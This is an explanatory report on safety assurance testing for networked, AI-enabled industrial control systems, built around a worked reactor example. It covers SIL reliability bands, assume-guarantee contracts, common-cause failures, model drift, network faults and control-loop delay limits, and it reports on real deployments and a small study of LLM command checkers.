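# Safety assurance testing of networked AI-enabled industrial devices and control systems

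## What are these systems, and what does assurance mean for them?

An industrial control system combines sensors, controllers, actuators, networks and operator screens to run a physical process, such as refining oil, treating water or distributing electricity. It is one form of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). The systems that heat and cool large buildings are also OT. Owners are now adding artificial intelligence to these systems, mostly machine-learning models trained on plant data or in simulation, mainly to save energy or raise output. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that other people can examine, that the resulting system poses an acceptably low risk to people, the plant and its surroundings. Much, but never all, of that evidence comes from tests.

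### A control loop and what surrounds it

An imaginary chemical reactor, with invented figures, serves as an example. The reaction gives off heat, which coolant carries away through a jacket around the vessel. The contents normally stay at 180 °C. An alarm sounds at 190 °C, an automatic shutdown (a "trip") acts at 200 °C, and people and plant are in danger at 220 °C (the "hazard"). Without cooling, the contents warm by 1 °C a minute, so a complete loss of cooling sets off the alarm after 10 minutes and the trip after 20. If the trip fails, the reactor reaches the hazard 40 minutes after cooling is lost.

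The system is built around a control loop. A flow meter on the coolant line sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed, repeating cycle. In each cycle, the PLC compares the measured flow with a target, called the setpoint, and uses the difference to calculate how far to open the coolant valve. The usual method is PID control, which combines the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. An actuator then moves the valve, the meter measures the new flow and the cycle repeats, typically many times a second. Nothing in this loop measures the reactor's temperature, so if the setpoint is too low, the PLC will accurately hold the flow at that low level.

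In the example, an AI model on a networked server reads the reactor's temperature and other plant data and from time to time sends the PLC a new coolant setpoint, chosen to use as little cooling as the process allows. An operator in a remote room watches the process on a screen, or human-machine interface, that shows values sent over the network. The operator's commands also travel over the network.

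The trip, by contrast, belongs to a safety instrumented system, a separate protection system that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Here the trip is hardwired: dedicated wires carry its signals, so it can act without the server, the network or the operator.

The Industrial Internet Consortium's *Key Safety Challenges for the IIoT* (2017) describes a building heated by steam boilers, each with its own control loop of sensor, controller and gas burner. An analytics program changes the boilers' setpoints in real time to cut energy costs. An out-of-range message could make a boiler hot enough to explode, but too low a temperature could also do damage by letting pipes freeze. Shutting the boilers off may therefore be unsafe too, and the consortium wanted them to keep operating safely even when the network connection failed.

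### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly sort plant equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from the physical process at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which includes a table of AI uses arranged by these levels. The table below condenses that one and adds the parts of the imaginary reactor.

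| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that the agencies list | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models or spotting deviations | Flow meter, temperature sensor, coolant valve |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state | The PLC |
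| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | The operator's screen |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, data archives | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | The server that runs the AI |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business networks | Workflow optimisation, including AI agents and language models; analysis of combined OT and IT data | Company offices |

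According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a prompt, typically at levels 4 and 5. The agencies say LLMs "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in OT because they can produce plausible falsehoods.

That division is already less clear in practice. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes AVA, a tool from the software company AspenTech that answers an operator's questions inside the viewer for a process controller. AspenTech's chief AI technologist, Heiko Claussen, shares the agencies' worry. He told the magazine that an LLM asked to explain a controller would make something up, so AVA takes its answers from process simulations and ranks the options it finds.

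More important for safety, the agencies' table entries for levels 2 and 3 leave out AI on a server that writes setpoints to a controller below it. The entries are all warnings, predictions and recommendations. The AI in the reactor example writes setpoints this way, and commercial systems already do so in refineries and office buildings. The agencies discuss such "active" AI elsewhere in the guidance and urge caution with it, because trouble can escalate before an operator notices.

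### Advice, setpoints and direct control

How much an AI can do to the process depends on what stands between its output and the valve.

An advisory system leaves the decision to a person. In November 2026 Evonik, a German chemicals company, described one that it uses at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating states with physical models that they had checked against plant data, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. In the production of the chemical 1-butene, a dashboard shows a recommended way to run the plant, and the operator decides whether to follow it. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

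An advisory system may also only warn operators. At the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a model piloted with the automation company Honeywell predicted dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators had acted on at least two of its alerts by June 2026, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). Another model in the pilot predicted drum levels with 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it. The decision to switch drums also depended on conditions that the model did not cover.

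A person who stands between an AI system and the plant protects the plant only if they can judge the system's advice. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator who cannot explain what a system is doing has to turn it off. He also worried that a less experienced operator might carry out a recommendation without knowing why the unit is misbehaving.

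With supervised setpoints, the AI changes the targets itself, conventional controllers still move the valves, and people set the bounds and can intervene. Big West Oil runs its refinery in North Salt Lake, Utah, partly this way, according to an account by the vendor, Imubit (2025), and an engineer from the refinery. The first application was on a debutaniser, a distillation tower that kept flooding because it was too small for its load. The controller learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) over hundreds of thousands of runs in a simulator built from the refinery's historical data. It then went live, adjusting the heat supplied at the bottom of the tower and the temperature of the liquid returned near the top. Operators set its constraints and targets and can switch it off. Throughput rose by 2%. In a later application on diesel, better predictions let the refinery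 run 4 to 5 °F closer to the product's specification limit.

Some of the savings at Evonik also come from reducing a margin that its plants had kept to be sure of product quality. The margins in these two cases protected quality, not safety, but the commercial incentive to operate closer to the limit would be the same if the limit were the imaginary reactor's 190 °C alarm.

An older example, from buildings, has an unusually clear rule for when the AI hands over control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at two sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI recommended setpoints for existing controllers to track and whether equipment should be on or off. Control returned to the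 building's ordinary rule-based sequence whenever no available action was safe. More recently, MIT has piloted the use of machine learning to adjust heating and cooling on its campus. Summer energy savings in one building ranged from 10% to 70%, and in 2026 the university was preparing to extend the programme to more buildings.

Under direct control, the AI sets the valve position itself, without a conventional control loop in between. The best-documented example is the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where operators used to adjust two valves on a butadiene distillation column about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes how the AI took over this task. Engineers first trained it in a simulator and reviewed its behaviour. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and entered the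 ones they accepted. The AI then controlled the valves directly in a 35-day (840-hour) trial in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Rule-based limits restricted its actions, and the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) stayed in force. ENEOS says the system has now run for more than four years without model-related problems, using about 40% less steam than manual control did.

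This record is real but narrow, covering only two valves on a column slow enough for people to run by hand. It also comes from interested parties. Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that supplied the AI, sponsored the conference coverage. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* covers the case without sponsorship, but its source for the claim that the system was still in use was a Yokogawa consultant.

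Direct control is spreading beyond that one column. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It reported 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), in November 2026 the company made AI control a standard function of CENTUM, its main plant control system, inside the controllers that execute the regulating loops. Le Fil IA is a French news service written by AI agents, and no human reads its articles before publication, so the details deserve some caution. If they are right, AI control at level 1 now comes with the product instead of requiring a special project.

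The same model can hold different degrees of authority at different times. At Yokkaichi, the model was an adviser for six months and then a direct controller. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI built to set the chilled-water valves of hotel air-conditioning units. So far it has run on 104 units only in "shadow", with its commands logged and never executed. Fixed code that the AI cannot alter limits the change in each valve's opening to 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. The researchers consider the system fit to take control, but make no claim about comfort or energy use, because only a trial with live valves can measure either. Evidence gathered at one degree of authority does not automatically hold at the next, because an adviser's bad suggestions may never reach the plant, leaving their effects unknown.

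It is hard to say how common any of this is. Chemical Processing reports a survey by the equipment maker Schneider Electric of 400 energy and chemicals executives, whose companies averaged 3.52 on a five-level scale of autonomy. At level 3, automation corrects defined abnormal conditions within programmed limits, and at level 4 it makes certain operating decisions alone. The head of a software firm told the magazine that many of his customers still work with paper, binders and walkie-talkies. Both companies have something to sell, but the magazine itself judges that most chemical plants are highly automated and still depend on human oversight.

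### Functional safety and the safety case

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly when needed. It includes the trip at 200 °C but not a thick vessel wall, which protects people without having to do anything.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a procedure in which engineers first identify hazards and judge how likely and how serious each one is. They then choose safeguards, specify what each must do and how reliably, and design the system to match. After verification and validation, the system is maintained and monitored for as long as it runs, and documented or certified where the sector requires it.

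Verification checks whether a system was built to its specification, and validation checks whether the system suits its purpose. For the reactor, a verification test might confirm that the trip acts at 200 °C and within the specified time. Validation has to establish that a trip at 200 °C keeps this reactor, with this feed and this much stored heat, below 220 °C, because a trip can meet its specification and still fail to do that.

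The required reliability of a safeguard is usually expressed as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades in IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, each grade limits the average probability that the function fails when it is needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, each grade limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

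| SIL | On demand: probability of failure when needed | Frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one failure in eleven years. The grade applies to the whole safety function, so for the trip it covers the sensor, the logic and the device that stops the reaction.

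Suppose that the imaginary reactor loses its cooling once every ten years and that the trip has a 0.005 probability of failing when needed, which is within SIL 2. Ignoring operator action, the reactor then reaches the hazard 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. If poor setpoints from the AI raise the number of dangerous temperature rises to one a year, the hazard occurs once in 200 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before. The AI has made the hazard ten times as frequent without being part of the safety function. Both results assume that whatever disturbs the cooling does not impair the trip.

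A clean operating record proves little by itself when measured against these bands. Four years of continuous running is about 35,000 hours. If no failure has occurred in that time, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the hours, or roughly 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is about nine times too high for SIL 1, the lowest grade. ENEOS never sought such a grade for its AI, and the calculation supports its manager's stated principle that the model should never be the only safety barrier.

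Machine learning also makes verification harder. Engineers can check an ordinary program against a specification, but a learned component's correct behaviour is defined by its training data. No data set covers every combination of inputs, so engineers have to assume that the component behaves sensibly for inputs the data doesn't cover. The National Academies found that mathematical proof does not yet scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing. They also warned that controllers produced by reinforcement learning can be highly effective and still become unstable.

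A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the reactor, the top claim might be that the contents will reach 220 °C no more than once in 2,000 years, with the AI free to move the coolant setpoint between two fixed limits, at this plant, with these operators. Narrower claims about the trip, the alarm and the AI support it, each with its test results or records and the reasoning that connects them to the claim. The argument holds only for the stated use and setting, so it must be redone if the AI's limits are widened or the operator moves to another building, even if every test result in it is still true.

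### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm the system might do to people, property and the environment, while security concerns protecting information and information systems so that data stays confidential, unaltered and available. CISA and its partners strictly separate the two terms, and in their guidance "safety" on its own always means functional safety.

A plant with no outside connections could once rely largely on fences and locked doors for security. In a connected plant, a wrong coolant setpoint has the same effect on the reactor whether a software fault or an intruder caused it. A safety case that considers only faults therefore omits some of the ways the reactor could reach 220 °C. Failure rates are little help in assessing intrusions because they describe parts that wear out or break at random, while an intruder chooses when to act and may disable several safeguards together.

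Security measures can conflict with safety. The Industrial Internet Consortium gives the example of a door control system, where all the doors should be open for fire safety but some should restrict access for security. Software updates raise a similar conflict because security staff want to fix a weakness as soon as someone finds it, but a significant change to safety-critical equipment requires new verification and validation. Many control systems therefore stay almost unchanged for years. The hardwired trip avoids some of these conflicts because network messages cannot reach it, though they can reach the AI, the PLC's setpoint and the operator's screen.

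## Why does evidence about a standalone device stop holding once it is connected?

The maker of the imaginary reactor's PLC can test it on a bench, varying the setpoint and a simulated flow signal to show that the controller holds the coolant flow within 2% of the setpoint. In the plant, an AI model on a server calculates the setpoint from readings sent over a network, and the right amount of coolant depends on what the rest of the reactor is doing. The bench result is still true, but it is now a small part of the case that the reactor will stay below 220 °C.

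| What the evidence depends on | Device alone on a bench | Same device in a connected plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Testers choose them and know they are correct | Other components produce them and a network carries them |
| State of other equipment | Testers fix it or leave it out | It keeps changing, and the device may receive no reading of it |
| Backups | Separate units, which mostly fail separately | Units may share a network switch, a power supply, software or an AI model |
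| The system itself | One version, fixed for the test | Updates, retraining and new equipment change it during its working life |

### A guarantee comes with assumptions

Engineers can describe a component with a contract in two parts: an assumption about its inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee about what it does when the assumption holds. Working out the safety of a whole system from such contracts is called assume-guarantee reasoning. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A and G are statements about behaviour over time. One recorded run of the system satisfies the contract if

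A ⇒ G,

which means that G is true or A is false. When runs vary at random, the probability of satisfying the contract is the total probability of the runs that pass this test.

A run in which the assumption fails therefore satisfies the contract whatever happens next. For the PLC, A might be "the setpoint is always high enough to remove the reaction's heat", and G "the coolant always removes the reaction's heat". Suppose the AI chooses a setpoint of 100 litres a minute, which is just enough, and a faulty unit conversion in a network gateway changes it to 60. The PLC holds the flow at 60. If warming is proportional to the missing coolant, the contents warm by 0.4 °C a minute, setting off the alarm after 25 minutes and the trip after 50. The PLC has satisfied its contract throughout, and repeating the bench test would reveal no fault in it. A late or lost message can also break an assumption.

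For the whole reactor to be safe, each component's guarantee has to establish the next one's assumption. The temperature sensor guarantees an accurate reading, and the network has to guarantee that it reaches the AI unaltered and in time. If that reading is correct and recent, the AI guarantees an adequate setpoint, which the network must deliver to the PLC in the same way. On the bench, technicians passed on the readings and setpoints by hand instead of over the network.

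In a factory example from the Industrial Internet Consortium, a robot arm unpacks boxes that a person supplies. A light curtain, a sensor made of light beams, signals to a safety PLC when a collision is more likely, and the PLC then limits the speed and torque of the arm's motor drives. Testing a drive alone can show that it slows down on command, but not that the command will arrive when someone reaches in. The consortium therefore also wanted rigorous verification and validation of the safety protocols that carry these signals.

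Contracts for learned components need longer lists of assumptions. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) include sensor quality, environmental conditions, limits on delay and how far the data may differ from the training data. They argue that a component's guarantee means something only once someone has shown that its assumptions hold. They also want each message between components to include a value's units, how long it is valid and its uncertainty, and they want components to report a value as unknown when they cannot guarantee it. The gateway's 60 litres a minute had the right format, so a format check alone would have passed it. The paper is a research agenda, mostly about vehicles and drones, and its proposals still need trials in plants.

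By the same reasoning, if the plant's engineers can establish that A holds, they can rely on the maker's evidence for G without repeating the test. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends analysing the whole system as well as studying its AI components in detail, because studying the components alone can miss risks that arise from interactions.

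### The right answer depends on other machines

Sometimes a component lacks the information it needs even though every input is correct. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) presents an "answerability audit" that separates this problem from poor reasoning by checking whether a model receives enough information to determine the right answer.

In their main example, a PLC has a chat interface, and the operator uses it to request a machine speed of 100 RPM. A safety rule requires zero speed while anything interrupts the machine's light curtain. The right response to the same command text is therefore to allow it if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions are met, but to deny it if someone's arm is in the beam.

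A checker that receives only the text of a command cannot reliably give the correct verdict when that verdict depends on the machine's state, whatever the size or training of the model. Let c be the command, s the state of the machine and σ(c, s) the correct verdict. Suppose two states, s₁ and s₂, require opposite verdicts, so that σ(c, s₁) ≠ σ(c, s₂). A deterministic checker computes some function f(c), so it returns the same verdict in both states and is wrong in one of them. A checker that answers at random does no better on average. If it gives the correct verdict for s₁ with probability q, it gives the correct verdict for s₂ with probability 1 − q, and the expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of two. The chance that two independent random answers are both right is q(1 − q), which is never more than a quarter.

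Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that require opposite answers. In 12 pairs, the states differ in a single value. For instance, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable with the tank at 40 °C and unacceptable at 92 °C. Four language models judged every case from the command alone, then with the safety rules added, and then with both the rules and the current machine values. The researchers asked each question five times, scored the most common answer, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right.

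| Model | Pairs correct: command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without machine state were luck, because the model had received identical text for both cases and its answers varied between repeats. When the state was supplied, three models improved, but Llama still denied 94% of all cases. The researchers then swapped the two states within each pair, which reversed the right answers. Mistral Small correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in 4 and Llama in 1. The better models were therefore responding to the state values, though the test cannot distinguish reasoning from pattern matching.

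Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden the problem. The 15 pairs belonged to a set of 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied every case and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed every case and scored 34%. Neither could tell a safe case from an unsafe one. The larger model scored almost twice as high only because most of the cases were unsafe, and a set of mostly safe cases would have reversed the ranking.

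Two commercial-style content filters, which screen text for harmful requests, did no better at this task. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 test commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. It did not have the machine state it needed to tell the two groups apart.

The experiment is small, and the researchers wrote the commands and all the rules except the filling station's, which came from a real PLC program. A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had defined the right answers, so its score shows only that the information was sufficient. No command ran on real or simulated equipment. The machine values were always complete, clean and current, which a plant network does not ensure. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger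 ones may well do better when they have the state, but the proof also covers stronger models, so they cannot do better without it.

The gap already exists in working prototypes. Taukoor and colleagues cite an interface through which a language model changes values on a spray-coating machine, with no safety check between the model and the controller. The problem is not confined to language models. In the imaginary reactor, a cut in coolant may be safe while the feed valve is closed and dangerous just after it opens, before the temperature starts to rise. If the AI's server receives no reading from the feed valve, the model gets the same inputs in both situations and cannot distinguish them, however well it performed in tests with a steady feed.

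### Backups that fail together

Plants often install two of the same component so that one can fail without making the plant unsafe. Suppose the reactor has two temperature sensors, either of which can set off the trip, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several parts which were assumed to fail independently. The usual way to allow for it is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If a tenth of the sensors' failures are shared, β is 0.1 and the sum has two parts:

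- Shared failures disable both sensors with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Separate failures coincide with probability (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081.

The total probability that both sensors fail is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent sensors. Better sensors reduce it less than one would expect. If each sensor fails with probability 0.001, independent sensors would both fail once in a million demands, but the tenth of failures they share raises that to about one in 10,000.

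The result is therefore very sensitive to β. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of simultaneous failures, gives generic values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment and larger ones for parts that share their environment, design or maintenance. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. From this field data, it proposed a β of 15% for instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, compared with 6% in the industry's 2013 handbook. Its values were also higher than the handbook's for every other equipment group reviewed, although the installations differed widely and some had no shared failures in certain groups.

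| β | Probability that both sensors fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 6% (2013 handbook) | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 15% (field review) | 0.0016 |

Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier reliability predictions for duplicated safety equipment may be too optimistic. Their data do not measure how much a network or an AI model adds to β, the fraction of failures that are common-cause, but there is good reason to expect an increase. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear plants, a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, a condition that lets the cause affect several components. Two sensors from different makers, on separate wires, have few coupling factors. If both send their readings through one gateway, a single fault in the gateway can corrupt both readings. Running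 two copies of an AI model on separate servers protects against the loss of a server, but an input that causes an error in one copy will normally cause an error in the other.

The previous section's estimate that the reactor would reach the hazard once in 2,000 years assumed that whatever disturbs the cooling does not affect the trip. Suppose the AI and the trip share a temperature sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low value, the AI cuts the coolant and the trip never acts. If 5% of cooling losses happen this way, the hazard occurs 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.0055 times a year, or about once in 180 years. A test of the trip with a working sensor would still give the same result as before.

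IEC 61508 has a concept of "non-interference" for parts that share equipment. As the Industrial Internet Consortium explains it, two components are logically separated if neither can affect the other's operation, even when they share a processor, memory or network. A separation kernel is a very small operating system that can separate programs on one computer in this way. It is simple enough to verify rigorously, but it does not help when both programs receive the same wrong reading.

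### The system changes after approval

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia shut down automatically and stayed down for 48 hours. The Washington Post's *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* traced the shutdown to an engineer who had installed a software update on a computer in the plant's business network. Technicians at the operating company knew that some business and control computers exchanged data in both directions, but the engineer did not know that this software synchronised them, or that restarting the business computer would force a reset on the control side.

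Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. A press report archived by the mailing list Information Security News says that the safety systems misinterpreted missing data, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records a real loss of the water supply to the reactor, with the cause still under investigation. The water level fell to about 90 inches above the top of the fuel before emergency systems restored it. Operators had to control one of these systems by hand after it began to oscillate, but the others worked as required. If the press is right about the update, an ordinary change to an office computer led to a reactor shutdown, and no test of the reactor's own controls would have included that computer. The think tank Chatham House later cited the case as evidence that nuclear operators "often do not understand the full ramifications"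 of connecting the two kinds of network, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear facilities vulnerable to hacks, report finds*.

Evidence about a learned component can also expire when nobody touches the software. CISA and its partners warn of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because it meets data unlike its training data, for instance after a change in the production process. Bensalem and colleagues give a formula that shows why. For a model N, they define the error as

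Σₓ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Oₚ(x),

where f(x) is the correct output for the input x. The bracket is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and Oₚ(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, known as the operational profile. They point out that this sum is the probability of failure on demand, the quantity that IEC 61508 limits for each SIL. The model determines the bracket, but the plant determines the profile.

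Suppose a model that detects dangerous temperature rises in the reactor misses 0.1% of them with the usual raw material and 5% with an alternative. When the alternative accounts for 1% of cases, the overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0015. If a change of supplier raises its share to 40%, the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.021, about 14 times as high. This moves the model from the SIL 2 range to the SIL 1 range, even though the model itself has not changed.

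Retraining is the obvious way to correct drift, and CISA and its partners advise continually refining models with new plant data. But a retrained model is a different component from the one that was tested. An owner can either freeze the model and accept drift, or retrain it and produce new evidence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that engineers need not verify the whole system again if the new version demonstrably meets the same contract and handles its inputs and outputs in the same way. They also note that drift can undermine evidence before it makes a plant unsafe. For example, a shift in the data may invalidate the tests that engineers used to choose an alarm threshold.

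### What is old, and what learned components add

A control engineer could fairly reply that conventional networked systems have all these problems too. Nothing in the accounts of Hatch involves AI. Interlocks have always depended on the state of other machines, and the proof about identical commands applies equally to a hand-programmed checker. Sensors drift and PID loops go out of tune as equipment ages. Engineers developed the beta factor and non-interference for conventional equipment, and both apply unchanged to a plant that uses AI.

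The assumptions, however, are harder to write down and check for a learned component. A PLC program can reject a setpoint outside a fixed range, but a neural network needs inputs that resemble its training data. Checking each reading separately cannot confirm this, because temperature, pressure and flow may all be within their normal ranges but in a combination absent from the training data. Unless someone adds a check, the network will still produce a number, which may look plausible.

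A learned component can also cause a hazard without malfunctioning. Bensalem and colleagues attribute such hazards to limited performance or an incomplete specification, and observe that standards such as IEC 61508 concentrate on malfunctions. Conventional software can have these flaws too, but its developers can at least aim for a program with no faults. Bensalem and colleagues write that failures in learned models are too easy to find for perfection to be likely. Some residual error is therefore normal, and its rate depends on the plant as well as the model.

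Language models can give different answers to the same input, because their developers usually build in some randomness. In the answerability audit, even with the randomness set low, Qwen gave the same answer all five times in only 19 of the 50 cases when it had the rules but no machine state. With the state supplied, it did so in 49. One passed test is therefore weak evidence about such a model, particularly if the plant may not provide information that the test supplied. Many predictive models and trained controllers do not have this problem, because they always return the same output for the same input.

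Finally, an AI that optimises a process changes the data it will receive. A PID loop holds the plant at a target that people chose, but an optimiser searches for cheaper operating points. The diesel application at Big West Oil, for example, let the refinery operate closer to its specification limit. Historical data come from the way people ran the plant before the AI was installed. If the AI changes how the plant runs, its operational profile moves away from the one on which engineers trained and tested it.

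## How do network faults become unsafe physical actions?

The reactor's PLC was bench-tested on the assumption that every setpoint would arrive on time and unaltered. A network can delay, alter or drop messages. The physical result depends on how fast the process changes and how each device responds to these faults.

### From the message to the process

The table shows how eight kinds of fault in the messages that carry the imaginary reactor's readings and setpoints affect the flow of coolant.

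| Fault | What happens to the messages | What can follow in the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | They arrive late | The AI responds to a temperature that has since changed |
| Jitter | The delay varies from one message to the next | A correction that suits one delay overshoots at another |
| Loss | Some never arrive | The PLC keeps an old setpoint when the reaction needs more coolant |
| Stale or reordered data | An old message arrives after a newer one, or in its place | An old, low setpoint replaces a new, higher one |
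| Clock error | Devices disagree about the time | An old reading passes as fresh, or the server rejects good ones |
| Partition | The network splits into parts that cannot reach each other | The PLC runs on alone while the operator's screen freezes |
| Traffic overload | A device receives more than it can process | The PLC responds late or stops responding |
| False data | They arrive intact but carry a wrong value | The AI cuts the coolant because a reading is too low |

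A lost message and a reordered one can have the same effect. Suppose an operator reduces the feed, so that the reactor needs only 60 litres of coolant a minute, and later restores it, so that the reactor needs 100 again. The AI sends a setpoint of 60, then one of 100. If the second message is lost, or arrives before the first, the PLC holds the flow at 60 and the reactor's contents warm by 0.4 °C a minute. If the AI repeats its setpoint every minute, the next message corrects the error, but if it transmits only when the setpoint changes, the error may last until the temperature has clearly risen.

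Random delays can make several readings arrive at once or out of order, according to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025). The paper studies controllers that use a reading only after they have received and used all the earlier ones. This rule preserves the order, but one slow message holds up every later reading.

Devices often detect old data by comparing a message's timestamp with their own clock, so a clock error can defeat the check. For example, if the AI's server rejects any temperature reading more than 30 seconds old and the sensor's clock is an hour fast, a reading taken at 10:00 is stamped 11:00. At 10:50, the server calculates its age as minus ten minutes and accepts the 50-minute-old reading. If the sensor's clock is an hour slow, the server rejects every reading. One-hour errors are plausible. In February 2007, the U.S. Nuclear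 Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned its licensees that new dates for daylight saving time could affect computers that rely on the time.

During a partition, the reactor's PLC still controls the coolant flow, but its setpoint no longer adjusts to the reactor's conditions. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the PLC then holds the last setpoint, which is safe only while conditions stay the same, or moves to a preset one. Full cooling is the obvious preset for this reactor. Other processes, such as the heating boilers described earlier, have no obvious preset because they can do damage both by overheating and by shutting off. Reconnection can also cause trouble if queued commands arrive together after the situation they were meant for has passed.

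False data can reduce a safety margin before anything else goes wrong. Suppose the AI and the alarm share a temperature sensor that reads 8 °C low, while the trip has its own sensor. The AI then keeps the contents at an actual temperature of 188 °C, and the alarm sounds at an actual temperature of 198 °C. If cooling then fails completely, the operator has two minutes between the alarm and the trip instead of ten.

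### How much delay a process can tolerate

A controller that acts on old readings goes on correcting an error after the error has gone. Let x be the difference between the pressure in a vessel and its target, and suppose the controller corrects it in proportion to a reading that is d seconds old:

dx/dt = −k x(t − d)

The constant k sets the strength of the correction. With k = 0.5 per second, a reading 1 bar above target makes the controller lower the pressure by 0.5 bar per second. The excess shrinks smoothly to zero if there is no delay. With delay, the controller is still responding to the earlier excess when the pressure reaches its target, so the pressure overshoots. The controller then responds late to the overshoot as well.

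To find the limit, try a solution of the form e^(λt). It satisfies the equation if λ = −k e^(−λd). The swings neither grow nor shrink when λ = iω, where ω is their frequency in radians per second. Substituting this and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

0 = k cos(ωd) and ω = k sin(ωd).

The smallest delay that satisfies both has ωd = π/2 and ω = k, so kd = π/2. The loop is stable only if kd is below π/2. With k = 0.5 per second, the delay must be less than π/(2 × 0.5), or about 3.1 seconds.

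| Delay in the pressure loop | What the pressure does after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.7 seconds | Returns to the target without swinging past it |
| 3 seconds | Swings about every 12 seconds, each swing about 12% smaller than the last |
| 3.14 seconds | Swings steadily about every 12.6 seconds |
| 4 seconds | Swings about every 15 seconds, each swing nearly twice as large as the last |

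One extra second of delay is therefore enough to make a stable loop unstable. In a real loop, lags in the valve and sensor use up part of the 3.1 seconds.

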